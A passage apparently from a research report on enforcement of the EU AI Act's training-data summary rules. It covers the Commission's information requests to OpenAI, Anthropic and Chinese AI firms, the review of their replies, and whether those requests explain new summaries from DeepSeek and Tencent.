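The Commission at first didn't name the companies that had received requests. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both published summaries by early August, so the requests to them were probably about security. She didn't name the Chinese companies, so outsiders can't tell whether Moonshot or Alibaba, for example, was among them.

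#### Replies and results

Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies, and notes that receiving a request doesn't mean a company has broken the law. Regnier had likewise said that the Commission was simply requesting information and that talks with all the companies were continuing. A request alone is therefore not enough for a measurer to record its recipient as non-compliant.

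The next known step was a request from the Commission to OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents, which Uuk (2026) reported on 24 November in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to follow up its requests with evaluations, fines and, if necessary, removal of models from the market. News coverage up to then mentions no finding or fine over a training summary.

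The requests may still have had an effect. The Lab could find no summary from DeepSeek or Tencent on 7 August, but both had one by 2 December. However, the AI Office's power to impose fines was also new in August, and the Lab kept searching, so it might have found some of the 41 extra summaries even without the requests. The best test would compare companies that received a request about training data with similar companies that didn't, but outsiders can't do this until the Commission publishes the names.
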